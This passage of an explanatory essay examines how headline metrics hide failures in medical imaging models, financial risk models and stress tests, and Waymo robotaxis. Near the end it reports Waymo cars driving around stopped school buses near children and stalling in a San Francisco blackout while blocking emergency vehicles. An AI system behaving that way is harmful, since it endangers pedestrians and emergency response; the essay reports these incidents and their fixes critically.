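In a hypothetical example, 80% of the images show a drain, and the model's AUC is 0.95 on those images and 0.70 on the rest, so its overall AUC is 0.90. A hospital that chose the model based on the overall AUC would get an AUC of only 0.70 on patients it had not yet diagnosed.

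Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such differences. Experts can add the missing labels, which is reliable but slow. Reviewers can look through a model's errors for something they have in common. An algorithm can group similar images without labels, so that researchers can compare error rates between the groups.

### Equal scores, different behaviour on a new camera

A network could learn to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain, the visible edge of the lung, or both. If both cues work on nearly all the training images, which one it relies on may depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that many different models perform equally well on the training data and the ordinary test but can behave differently elsewhere.

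They also ran their random-seed test on a classifier for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. As with the pixelated images, copies that performed about equally well on ordinary photographs differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

A clinic that buys a new camera would therefore have to test the exact copy of the model it uses. This also matters for sepsis alerts, because each health system in the four-system study had tuned version 2 on its own records and was in effect using a slightly different model.

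### Better at one hospital, worse at the next

If the higher-scoring model were the poorer choice for many patients, the scores would steer a buyer toward the wrong model, which would be worse than a tie. Earlier research made this look unlikely, because models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that this pattern often results from averaging over different kinds of cases.

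An invented example shows how. At the new hospital, 40% of patients belong to a group that nobody has labelled:

| Model | First hospital | New hospital, all patients | Unlabelled group (40%) | Everyone else (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 69% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 85% | 73% | 55% | 85% |
| C | 90% | 77% | 50% | 95% |

Model C is the most accurate at both hospitals but the least accurate in the unlabelled group. It may rely on a feature, perhaps a chest drain, that happens to go with the right answer in the training data but not in this group. Such a link is called a *spurious correlation*.

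Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without labels. In their chest X-ray experiment, they used 1,800 models of many designs, trained on four public image collections to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. They tested each model on held-out images from these collections and on 71,433 images from another hospital, and recorded which models got each of that hospital's images right.

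An algorithm then gave every new image a weight between 0 and 1, roughly the degree to which it belonged in the selection. It adjusted the weights step by step to minimize the correlation, across models, between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the selected new images. A penalty kept the selection close to a chosen size. The researchers repeated this for sizes from ten images upwards.

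A correlation of 1 means the two accuracies rise together along a straight line, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Over all the new images, the correlation was 0.85. In a selection of 30,000 images it was −0.99, and in one of 50,000 it was −0.83. It was still clearly negative at 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, and almost zero at 60,000.

The often-quoted range of 6% to 75% comes from repeating the search on seven test sets, which also included photographs of wild animals, tissue slides and online comments. For each set, Salaudeen and colleagues report the largest selection in which the correlation was still −0.3 or lower. This ranged from 6% of the images in a set of sketches to 75% of the chest X-rays. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as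 saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is looser than what they measured, because a correlation of −0.3 means that models with higher scores tend to do somewhat worse on the selected images, and the best model need not come last.

The correlation also doesn't show how much worse the models do on the selected images. These make up 77% of all images (55,000 of 71,433), so large losses on them would have pulled the overall trend down too. Since that trend is upward, a better model can lose, on average, at most about 0.3 percentage points on the selected images for every point it gains on the rest.

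### Would a search always find bad images?

With more than 70,000 images to choose from, an algorithm could find some that look bad by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. The answers of this last group were not used to select the images, so a coincidence in the first group would probably not have reappeared in it.

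But many of the models had similar designs and could share the same quirks. In a stricter test, the researchers kept whole families of designs on one side of the split. The effect on chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear. However, they tested new models only on the same images, so it is unclear whether the pattern would recur in new patients at the hospital.

For the sketches, the search found a selection of only 250 images, and the researchers warn that selections this small may not be informative. At the larger sizes, random selections of chest X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.84, so taking a subset does not by itself reverse the trend.

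Image difficulty may contribute to the reversal, but it can't account for most of it. To test whether OODSelect simply collects difficult images, the researchers selected the images that the most models got wrong. In small selections, the correlation was zero, as it would be if every model failed on every image. In selections of 5,000 to 10,000 chest X-rays, it ranged from −0.37 to −0.44, compared with −0.98 to −0.99 for the OODSelect images.

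Wrong labels are harder to rule out. Suppose an X-ray shows a disease but is labeled disease-free. A good model will detect the disease and be marked wrong, while a poor one may miss it and be marked right. With enough such images, better models would appear to do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues treat label errors as one form of general difficulty. Their comparison with the hardest images is evidence against randomly scattered errors as the explanation, but errors concentrated in particular diseases could still explain part of the result.

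There is some evidence that the selections contain real groups of patients. Selections of different sizes overlapped more than they would by chance. The selected chest X-rays also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed medical devices or certain diseases of the membrane around the lungs. One category of these diseases appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, a difference too small to explain the reversal by itself.

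The researchers also tried general-purpose models that link images with text and had no specific training for these tasks. For these models, the correlation on the selected images stayed positive, at 0.94 for chest X-rays. The researchers advise against reading this as robustness. The images were either all new to these models or all in their training data, so the test could not compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

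### The price of splitting results by subgroup

Testing each subgroup separately can reveal failures that an average hides, but the samples quickly become small. If a model catches 60% of n sepsis cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). With 400 cases, that is about 5 percentage points either way. With 25 cases, it is about 19 points, so the 60% result is consistent with a true sensitivity of either 45% or 75%.

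In an extreme example from the study by Dutta and colleagues, only one of 1,397 patients admitted from obstetrics had sepsis under one definition. The AUC for this group was 0.04, far worse than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The interval looks precise because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same patients, which could only reproduce that one case. Under another definition, the group again had a single case, but the AUC was 0.80.

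Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model works equally well in 20 groups, and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Requiring stronger evidence in each group lowers that chance but makes real failures harder to detect. Dividing patients by several characteristics at once makes the problem worse. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four hospitals make 200 groups, so 2,000 sepsis cases would average ten per group.

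Even a reliable difference between groups may not come from a flaw in the software. When Dutta and colleagues looked at sepsis within eight hours of a prediction, version 2 had an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the patients, since nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The software may be working as well as it can there, but intensive care staff still get less help from it.

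The choice of which patient groups to compare also matters. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major differences beyond that. But the model did worse in the systems where more patients developed sepsis later in their stay, and it could give no reliable early score to patients without a blood count. A check by demographic group alone would not have revealed either weakness.

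Often nobody has recorded what the failing cases have in common. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), for example, subtle differences in how a hospital takes its images can reduce accuracy without appearing in clinical records or triggering software that detects unusual images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically important failures do not always match the patient information developers have. Grouping images by the network's internal representation may not help, because training tends to make a network insensitive to such differences, and its representation may no longer contain them.

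OODSelect works without labels but requires hundreds or thousands of trained models for each dataset, and it produces a list of images without describing what they share. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions with language and vision models, but the results were inconsistent. Doctors given such a list would still have to work out which of their next patients needed a second look.

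## Finance: low volatility before large losses, and stress tests that passed failing firms

Investors usually judge a strategy by its average return and volatility, and both can look excellent until the first large loss. A financial record may contain no failures before then, whereas a hospital can find a patient group with poor results by breaking down its data by group, because the failures are already there.

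### A losing strategy with a perfect record

Suppose a strategy gains 1 in 99% of months and loses 120 in the other 1%, with each month independent of the rest. These are invented figures, but anyone who sells insurance against a market crash faces a similar pattern of small, regular premiums and a rare, very large payout. The average monthly result is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 120 = −0.21.

The strategy loses money, but the chance of 60 months without a large loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The possible five-year records are:

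| Large losses in five years | Chance | Total result | Measured monthly volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | +60 | 0 |
| One | 33% | −61 | 15.5 |
| Two or more | 12% | −182 or worse | 21.7 or more |

The true volatility is about 12 a month, which no five-year record can show. If 1,000 managers ran this strategy independently, about 550 would have flawless records after five years, and investors who relied on records would choose from that group. A trading program trained only on one of those flawless records would have no evidence against the strategy either.

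By the rule of three, 60 months without a large loss rule out only loss probabilities above about 5% a month. The strategy loses money whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 121, so it would take about 30 years without a large loss to show that it was profitable. Even then, an analyst would need to know that the loss could be as large as 120, which can't be learned from a record with no large losses. The analyst would have to calculate from the contracts what the strategy would owe in a crash.

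### When calm makes the risk larger

In this example the 1% chance never changes, but the record doesn't show it. A calm period can also increase the risk, because lenders who have seen few defaults may lend more, and to weaker borrowers. The economist Hyman Minsky summed this up as "stability is destabilizing". A longer record helps to uncover a hidden risk that stays constant, but it is less useful when the risk is growing, because most of the record would date from a time when people were taking less risk.

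Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, looked for this effect in stock market data from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for the United States and Britain. They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of twelve monthly inflation-adjusted returns. Normal volatility differs between countries and eras, so they compared each year with a slow-moving trend calculated only from earlier data. They then tested whether volatility over the previous five years helped predict the start of a banking crisis, controlling for national income, inflation, public debt and political institutions.

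When they included those other factors, long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. For each 1% that volatility fell below its trend, they estimate that the probability of a crisis rose by 1.01%. The estimate was 0.64% with a single year of data and 0.84% with ten. They suggest that calm has to last for some years before it changes people's expectations, and that after a very long spell people no longer see it as unusual.

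Low volatility had an AUC (the measure used for the sepsis alerts) of 0.76 as a warning signal. A typical signal of that quality might catch 70% of crises and raise a false alarm in 30% of other years. Danielsson and colleagues cite a rate of one banking crisis every 37 years for a typical OECD country. At that rate, about 6% of the warnings would be correct. Low volatility may justify closer supervision of banks, but it is poor evidence that a crisis is coming.

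The proposed mechanism involves credit and *leverage*, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. Many banks use volatility to decide how much risk they can take. Suppose a bank caps its position multiplied by volatility at 10. At a volatility of 20%, it can hold 50. If volatility falls to 10%, it can hold 100 with the same measured risk. If volatility then returns to 20%, the bank is at twice its limit and has to sell half its position, probably while other banks with similar rules are selling too.

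Danielsson and colleagues found evidence for both channels. In 37 countries since the 1960s, unusually high lending followed long periods of low volatility. In 31 countries since the 1980s, unusually high leverage in the financial sector also followed such periods, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of credit.

The relationship doesn't hold everywhere. The researchers found no significant link before 1914, when stock markets mattered less and most banks were partnerships. They also found none using a different list of crises, which covered 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2006. Their own list showed no link either when they restricted it to those countries and years, so the period may matter more than the definition of a crisis. Historical data of this kind cannot establish that calm caused the extra lending, since something else, such as easy monetary policy, might have produced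 both. The result did hold when the researchers accounted for interest rates.

### How a supervisory stress test works

Supervisors use stress tests to estimate what would happen to a bank in conditions that its recent record does not contain. A test has three parts. The scenario describes bad conditions, such as a recession with falling house prices. The loss model estimates how much the bank would lose in them. The capital threshold is the minimum capital that the bank must have left at the end. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

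Take an invented bank with loans of 100 and capital of 8, which must still have capital of 4.5 after the scenario. The loss model predicts that 10% of the loans will default, and the bank loses 40% of the value of each, so its losses are 4. It earns 1 from its other loans:

8 + 1 − 4 = 5.

The bank passes. But if 15% of the loans would default in that scenario, it would lose 6 and have only 3 left. A bank can pass because it is strong, because the scenario is mild, or because the loss model is wrong.

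A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works backwards. This bank falls below the threshold when its losses exceed 4.5, which happens at default rates above 11.25%. It runs out of capital at 22.5%. Analysts then ask what could cause defaults on that scale, such as a housing crash, mass unemployment or several years of careless lending. They don't have to guess how bad the scenario should be, and they may find causes that nobody had thought to test.

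Like a search for failures in software, a reverse stress test does not show how likely a failure is. It may also rely on the same loss model as the ordinary stress test. If that model underestimates how strongly defaults respond to house prices, it will seem that only an implausibly large fall in prices could ruin the bank.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders and guarantee payments to the investors who fund the loans. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When the test came into force in 2002, prominent economists concluded that if the two companies met the standard,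 their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed part of the test to find out what went wrong. They focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They had no access to the companies' loan records, so they used a large commercial data set that closely resembled those records.

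Every quarter, OFHEO's test projected the mortgages the companies then held through ten years of stress. A statistical model predicted how many borrowers would default or repay early, based on the loan's age, its size relative to the home's value, and the chance that the borrower owed more than the home was worth. The test assumed that house prices would move as they had in one region of the southern United States from 1984 to 1993. The companies needed enough capital to survive all ten years, plus a margin of 30%.

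The loss model was out of date. OFHEO had estimated it from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Frame and colleagues fed the model the house prices and interest rates that followed, so any remaining error could not come from the scenario. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The real figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. In the older data, borrowers who had financed more than 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

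The researchers then re-estimated the model every quarter, using only the latest seven years of data. This roughly halved the forecast errors during the housing bust. In a third version they added credit scores, whether borrowers had documented their income, local unemployment and county house prices. That version predicted the sharp rise in defaults, though it then predicted too many. Most of the change in the forecasts came from adding unemployment and county house prices.

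The table shows the capital each version would have required for these mortgages under OFHEO's own scenario, as a share of the amount outstanding. The legal minimum was 0.45%.

| Loss model | Capital needed in the third quarter of 2008 | When it first exceeded the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
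| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.70% | Near the end of 2007 |

The original model raised its first warning in the quarter in which the companies failed.

*The scenario was too mild.* House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in OFHEO's scenario and by almost 18% in reality. The scenario also had prices rising slightly for the first ten quarters, just when new mortgages become most likely to default. With the real path of prices, even the original loss model would have produced a capital requirement above the legal minimum in the fourth quarter of 2007. Correcting only the scenario would therefore have given about nine months' warning, roughly the same as updating only the model. Using the real price path with the best loss model would have given two years.

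That two-year figure depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how prices would move. A national fall of that size had no precedent in the available data, and most of the market failed to predict it too. Frame and colleagues do not think a scenario is flawed just because reality turns out worse. A test severe enough to make failure impossible might prevent so much mortgage lending that the harm would outweigh the benefit of stability. They are more critical of the scenario's ten quarters of rising prices.

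*The test covered only mortgages that the companies already held, not loans they would buy later.* More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. This is why even the improved versions of the test gave the companies a clean result for most of the period. Taken literally, those results imply that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital at all, which the researchers find implausible. The alternative would have been to guess how many loans the companies would buy and how risky those would be, which a government watchdog advised against in 2002 as too speculative.

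OFHEO had legal and political reasons for not changing the model. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any important change then required a public rule-making process. The agency also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies it supervised had great influence there. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. Disclosure let the companies calculate their requirements in advance and would have allowed them to take on risks that the model captured badly.

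### A credit model with a perfect score

Banks now use machine learning to predict which borrowers will default. Such a model can go out of date in the same way OFHEO's did. Applicants may also manipulate it by altering what they report to get a loan.

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested whether that weakness grows when markets are turbulent. She used the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, to group loans that Lending Club, a US online lender, issued in 2014 and 2015. Values below 15 counted as calm and values above 20 as stressed. She trained one model on each group and tested each on 2,000 loans held out from training. An algorithm then made small changes to the loan data, designed to cause wrong predictions.

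| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC after the attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |

The AUC fell almost twice as far in the stressed group, by 0.088 compared with 0.045. A bank that compared only the original scores would have seen no difference between the models.

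But an AUC of 1.0000 is a perfect score, and nobody can predict default that well from a loan application. Baviskar attributes the score to how clearly the chosen data separate the two groups. Some of the data probably reveal the outcome, as antibiotic orders did in the first Epic sepsis model. A record of payments received, for example, would show which borrowers had stopped paying. If so, the attack mostly tampered with information that a lender would not have when deciding on a loan, and the result is weak evidence about a model that a bank could use.

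A perfect score also hides differences because it cannot go any higher. Before the attack, the stressed model already made six errors in 2,000 loans, and the calm one made three.

The other measures do not show the same pattern. Accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in the calm group, and the most extreme losses barely changed in either group. When the models flagged the riskier half of the loans, the attack raised the share of defaults they missed from 0.9% to 2.3% in the calm group and from 1.6% to 5.8% in the stressed group. The paper describes this as a nearly threefold difference. Each test set had about 350 defaults, so the models missed roughly 5 more in the calm group and 15 more in the stressed group. When the models flagged only the riskiest tenth, the two groups were about equal.

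The models also differed in more than market conditions. The calm group contained 166,027 loans and the stressed group 100,976, so the second model may have been easier to mislead because it was trained on less data. The stock market turbulence in 2014 or 2015 also did not amount to a recession. The experiment is a reasonable design for a stress test, but it needs repeating with a model that has a believable baseline score and with training sets of equal size.

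### The British call for AI stress tests

On 20 January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee said that British regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee noted that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran cyber or market stress tests specific to AI, and called on both to start. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) says the tests are meant to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

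Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank in April with a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI. She described three pieces of work but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank is analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and core financial markets, so that its general stress tests cover a wide range of outcomes. It is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI trading agents.

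The FCA's reply seems to have offered less on stress testing. The summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) mentions talks with industry, a service that lets firms experiment with AI on real-world data, and a review of AI's long-term effect on retail finance, but no stress test.

The Bank's caution is based partly on its assessment of how firms use AI now. Its Financial Policy Committee found in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk was likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. Like OFHEO's test, a stress test based on today's use could therefore give a reassuring result because it leaves out whatever firms adopt next. Predicting future adoption is as speculative as predicting future mortgages was, which is a good reason to run several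 scenarios and repeat them often.

A loss model for AI trading would be harder to build than OFHEO's. A mortgage model predicts how borrowers behave, and there are decades of data on that. A model of AI trading would have to predict how programs respond to a crash they have never encountered, and firms may replace those programs within months.

### Whether similar models would sell together

FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports that the Committee's main worry about markets was that AI trading systems could amplify herd behaviour in a shock, with many firms making similar automated decisions. Supervisors could miss this if they tested each firm separately, because every firm might be able to sell its holdings safely when the others were not selling.

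Suppose each of N firms sells heavily on a share p of days, and the correlation between any two firms' decisions is ρ. The variance of the share of firms selling on a given day is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

With 100 firms that each sell on 5% of days, the average share selling is 5% whatever the correlation between them. If the firms decide independently, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so a day on which a quarter of them sell is practically impossible. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 12 points, and such days will happen. Adding more firms reduces only the part of the variation that is independent between firms, so a market of 1,000 firms with the same correlation would be hardly any steadier. A robotaxi fleet has the same problem when all its cars request help at once. In a market, each sale also lowers prices, which may cause other programs to sell.

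Some indirect evidence suggests that trading programs might share blind spots if they learn from the same price history or run on the same few companies' models. Firms that rely on the same measure of risk can already move together without AI, as when banks expand because volatility has fallen and then have to sell when it rises. Before 2008, OFHEO, the credit rating agencies and most investors all failed to allow for the national fall in house prices. AI weather models also seemed to share blind spots on record-breaking events.

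Other evidence suggests that AI trading systems may not herd. D'Amour and colleagues found that their image classifiers could behave differently in unusual conditions despite similar training. Firms also differ in what they own, whom they trade for and how long they can wait, so two firms with the same forecast may trade in opposite directions. Human traders herd too, so AI would make markets more fragile only if it herded more than the people it replaced.

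None of this measures how AI agents behave in a real market under stress. Breeden presents that question as open. The Bank's simulations are meant to establish the conditions under which trading agents would herd, and they could also explore whether giving the agents objectives that take account of public policy goals would reduce herding. How much supervisors can learn from the simulations depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

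## Robotaxis: few crashes, and a fleet stopped by a blackout

Robotaxis are taxis driven by software, with no one at the wheel. The leading US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The usual headline metric is crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers in the same places. By that measure Waymo's record is very good, and independent evidence mostly supports it. But because the metric counts collisions, it hardly reflects other failures, such as blocking a fire engine or driving past children getting off a school bus.

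### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in these areas without a human driver. The crash counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
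|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't explain the gap between three and 58. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number, given three crashes, is about 0.6 to 8.8.

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. They include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so the analysts assume that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and scale the human figure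 up. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The analysts did not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbags in this way.

Waymo produced the comparison itself, but the method has passed peer review and anyone can download the data. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer human-driven cars would close little of the gap.

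The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for estimating how robotaxis affect the number of injuries in a city, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and these cities get little snow.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash whose rate falls by more than the total must shrink as a share of all crashes. The rear-end rate fell by less than the total, so these crashes are a larger share for Waymo despite their lower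 rate. Because the comparison ignores fault, it doesn't show how often the robotaxi was the car in front.

Analysts see two limits in the data, according to Quartz (2026): the cars drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

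Waymo reports fatal and serious-injury crashes as one category. It says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

The rule of three shows why. When an event has not occurred in any trial, the rule divides 3 by the number of trials to get an upper limit on the event's rate. If none of the 271.3 million miles had involved a death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 3 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.11 per 100 million miles. The US average in 2013 was 1.09. So even a record with no deaths would not quite have shown that Waymo's death rate was no higher than that average. The average is also only a rough standard for city streets, because it covers all kinds of roads.

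In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 average for human drivers.

A fleet that sometimes kills people needs far more. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, an analyst has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock then asked how many miles it would take to show that a fleet was 20% better than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's, the distance is

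n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]².

With λ₀ at 1.09 and λ₁ at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, a 20% improvement, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover it. Demonstrating an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

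That conclusion still holds for a new system, but two of the assumptions behind the longest times no longer fit Waymo. Its fleet has thousands of cars, and its improvement over human drivers may be much larger than 20%. Suppose Waymo has cut deaths by 80%, about as much as injuries. Human drivers would cause about six deaths over 580 million miles, and they would cause two or fewer only one time in twenty. A fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have two or fewer about 87% of the time. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. But the result would cover a mix of old and new software, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases.

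Another objection is that nobody relies on mileage alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a system safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to the confidence the engineering already justified. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

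On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police had to direct traffic. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. It sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker sends back advice but does not steer, and the car normally then continues. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still while they waited for an answer.

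According to Axios, videos showed robotaxis stopped at blocked intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were obstructing emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and told its cars to pull over. Tow-truck operators said they removed Waymo cars for hours. Rides resumed on Sunday afternoon.

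Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself, and the city's rail services had trouble too. The backlog may not fully explain the stalled cars. The outage disrupted mobile networks, and several experts suspected that cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that possibility and two others. The cars' software may have rejected the advice it received, or Waymo may have had no good system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

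### Why a backlog can appear suddenly

A blackout can leave robotaxis stuck in the road even if each car behaves as usual, as an example with invented figures shows. Cars ask remote staff for help at 5% of crossings with dark signals, and the staff can handle 60 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, the fleet makes 10 such crossings an hour, which produces one request every two hours, so no queue forms. In a large blackout, it makes 1,400 an hour, which produces 70 requests, so the queue grows by 10 cars an hour. After five hours, 50 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will stand in the road for 50 minutes.

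If requests arrive at random, delays start before staff reach their limit. For a single worker who takes a minute per request on average, with the times varying randomly, standard queueing theory gives a long-run average wait of

λ / [μ(μ − λ)] hours,

where λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the 60 that the worker can clear.

| Crossings per hour | Requests per hour | Average wait for an answer |
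|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Under a second |
| 600 | 30 | 1 minute |
| 1,100 | 55 | 11 minutes |
| 1,180 | 59 | 59 minutes |
| 1,400 | 70 | Keeps growing |

In every row, 95% of crossings need no help, so an engineer who measured that share would see a constant success rate. An engineer who measured waiting times in small outages would find almost no waiting. Waymo says its confirmation rule was set during its early deployment and had worked well in smaller outages.

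The real situation was probably worse than the example, because a stalled car can block others and cause more requests. Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

Waymo updated its software to give its cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, lowering the share of crossings at which a car requests a human check from 5% to 1% would let the same staff handle 6,000 crossings an hour instead of 1,200. Doubling the staff instead would raise the limit only to 2,400. But with fewer requests, fewer crossings get a human check, and how much this reduces safety depends on how often those checks prevent mistakes.

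### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car that did not stay stopped for one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. According to its opening document, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm.

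The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported six cases of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses in the city since May. The Austin school district documented 19 since the start of the school year. In one of them, the robotaxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Nobody was hurt in any of these cases.

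In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update that it had already installed by 17 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep robotaxis from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the filing at more length. While a robotaxi was yielding to a stopped bus, the software could classify the robotaxi as an obstruction and drive on to clear the way. The recall covered software released from 20 August onwards, but Atlanta's reports go back to May, so this fault may not explain all of them.

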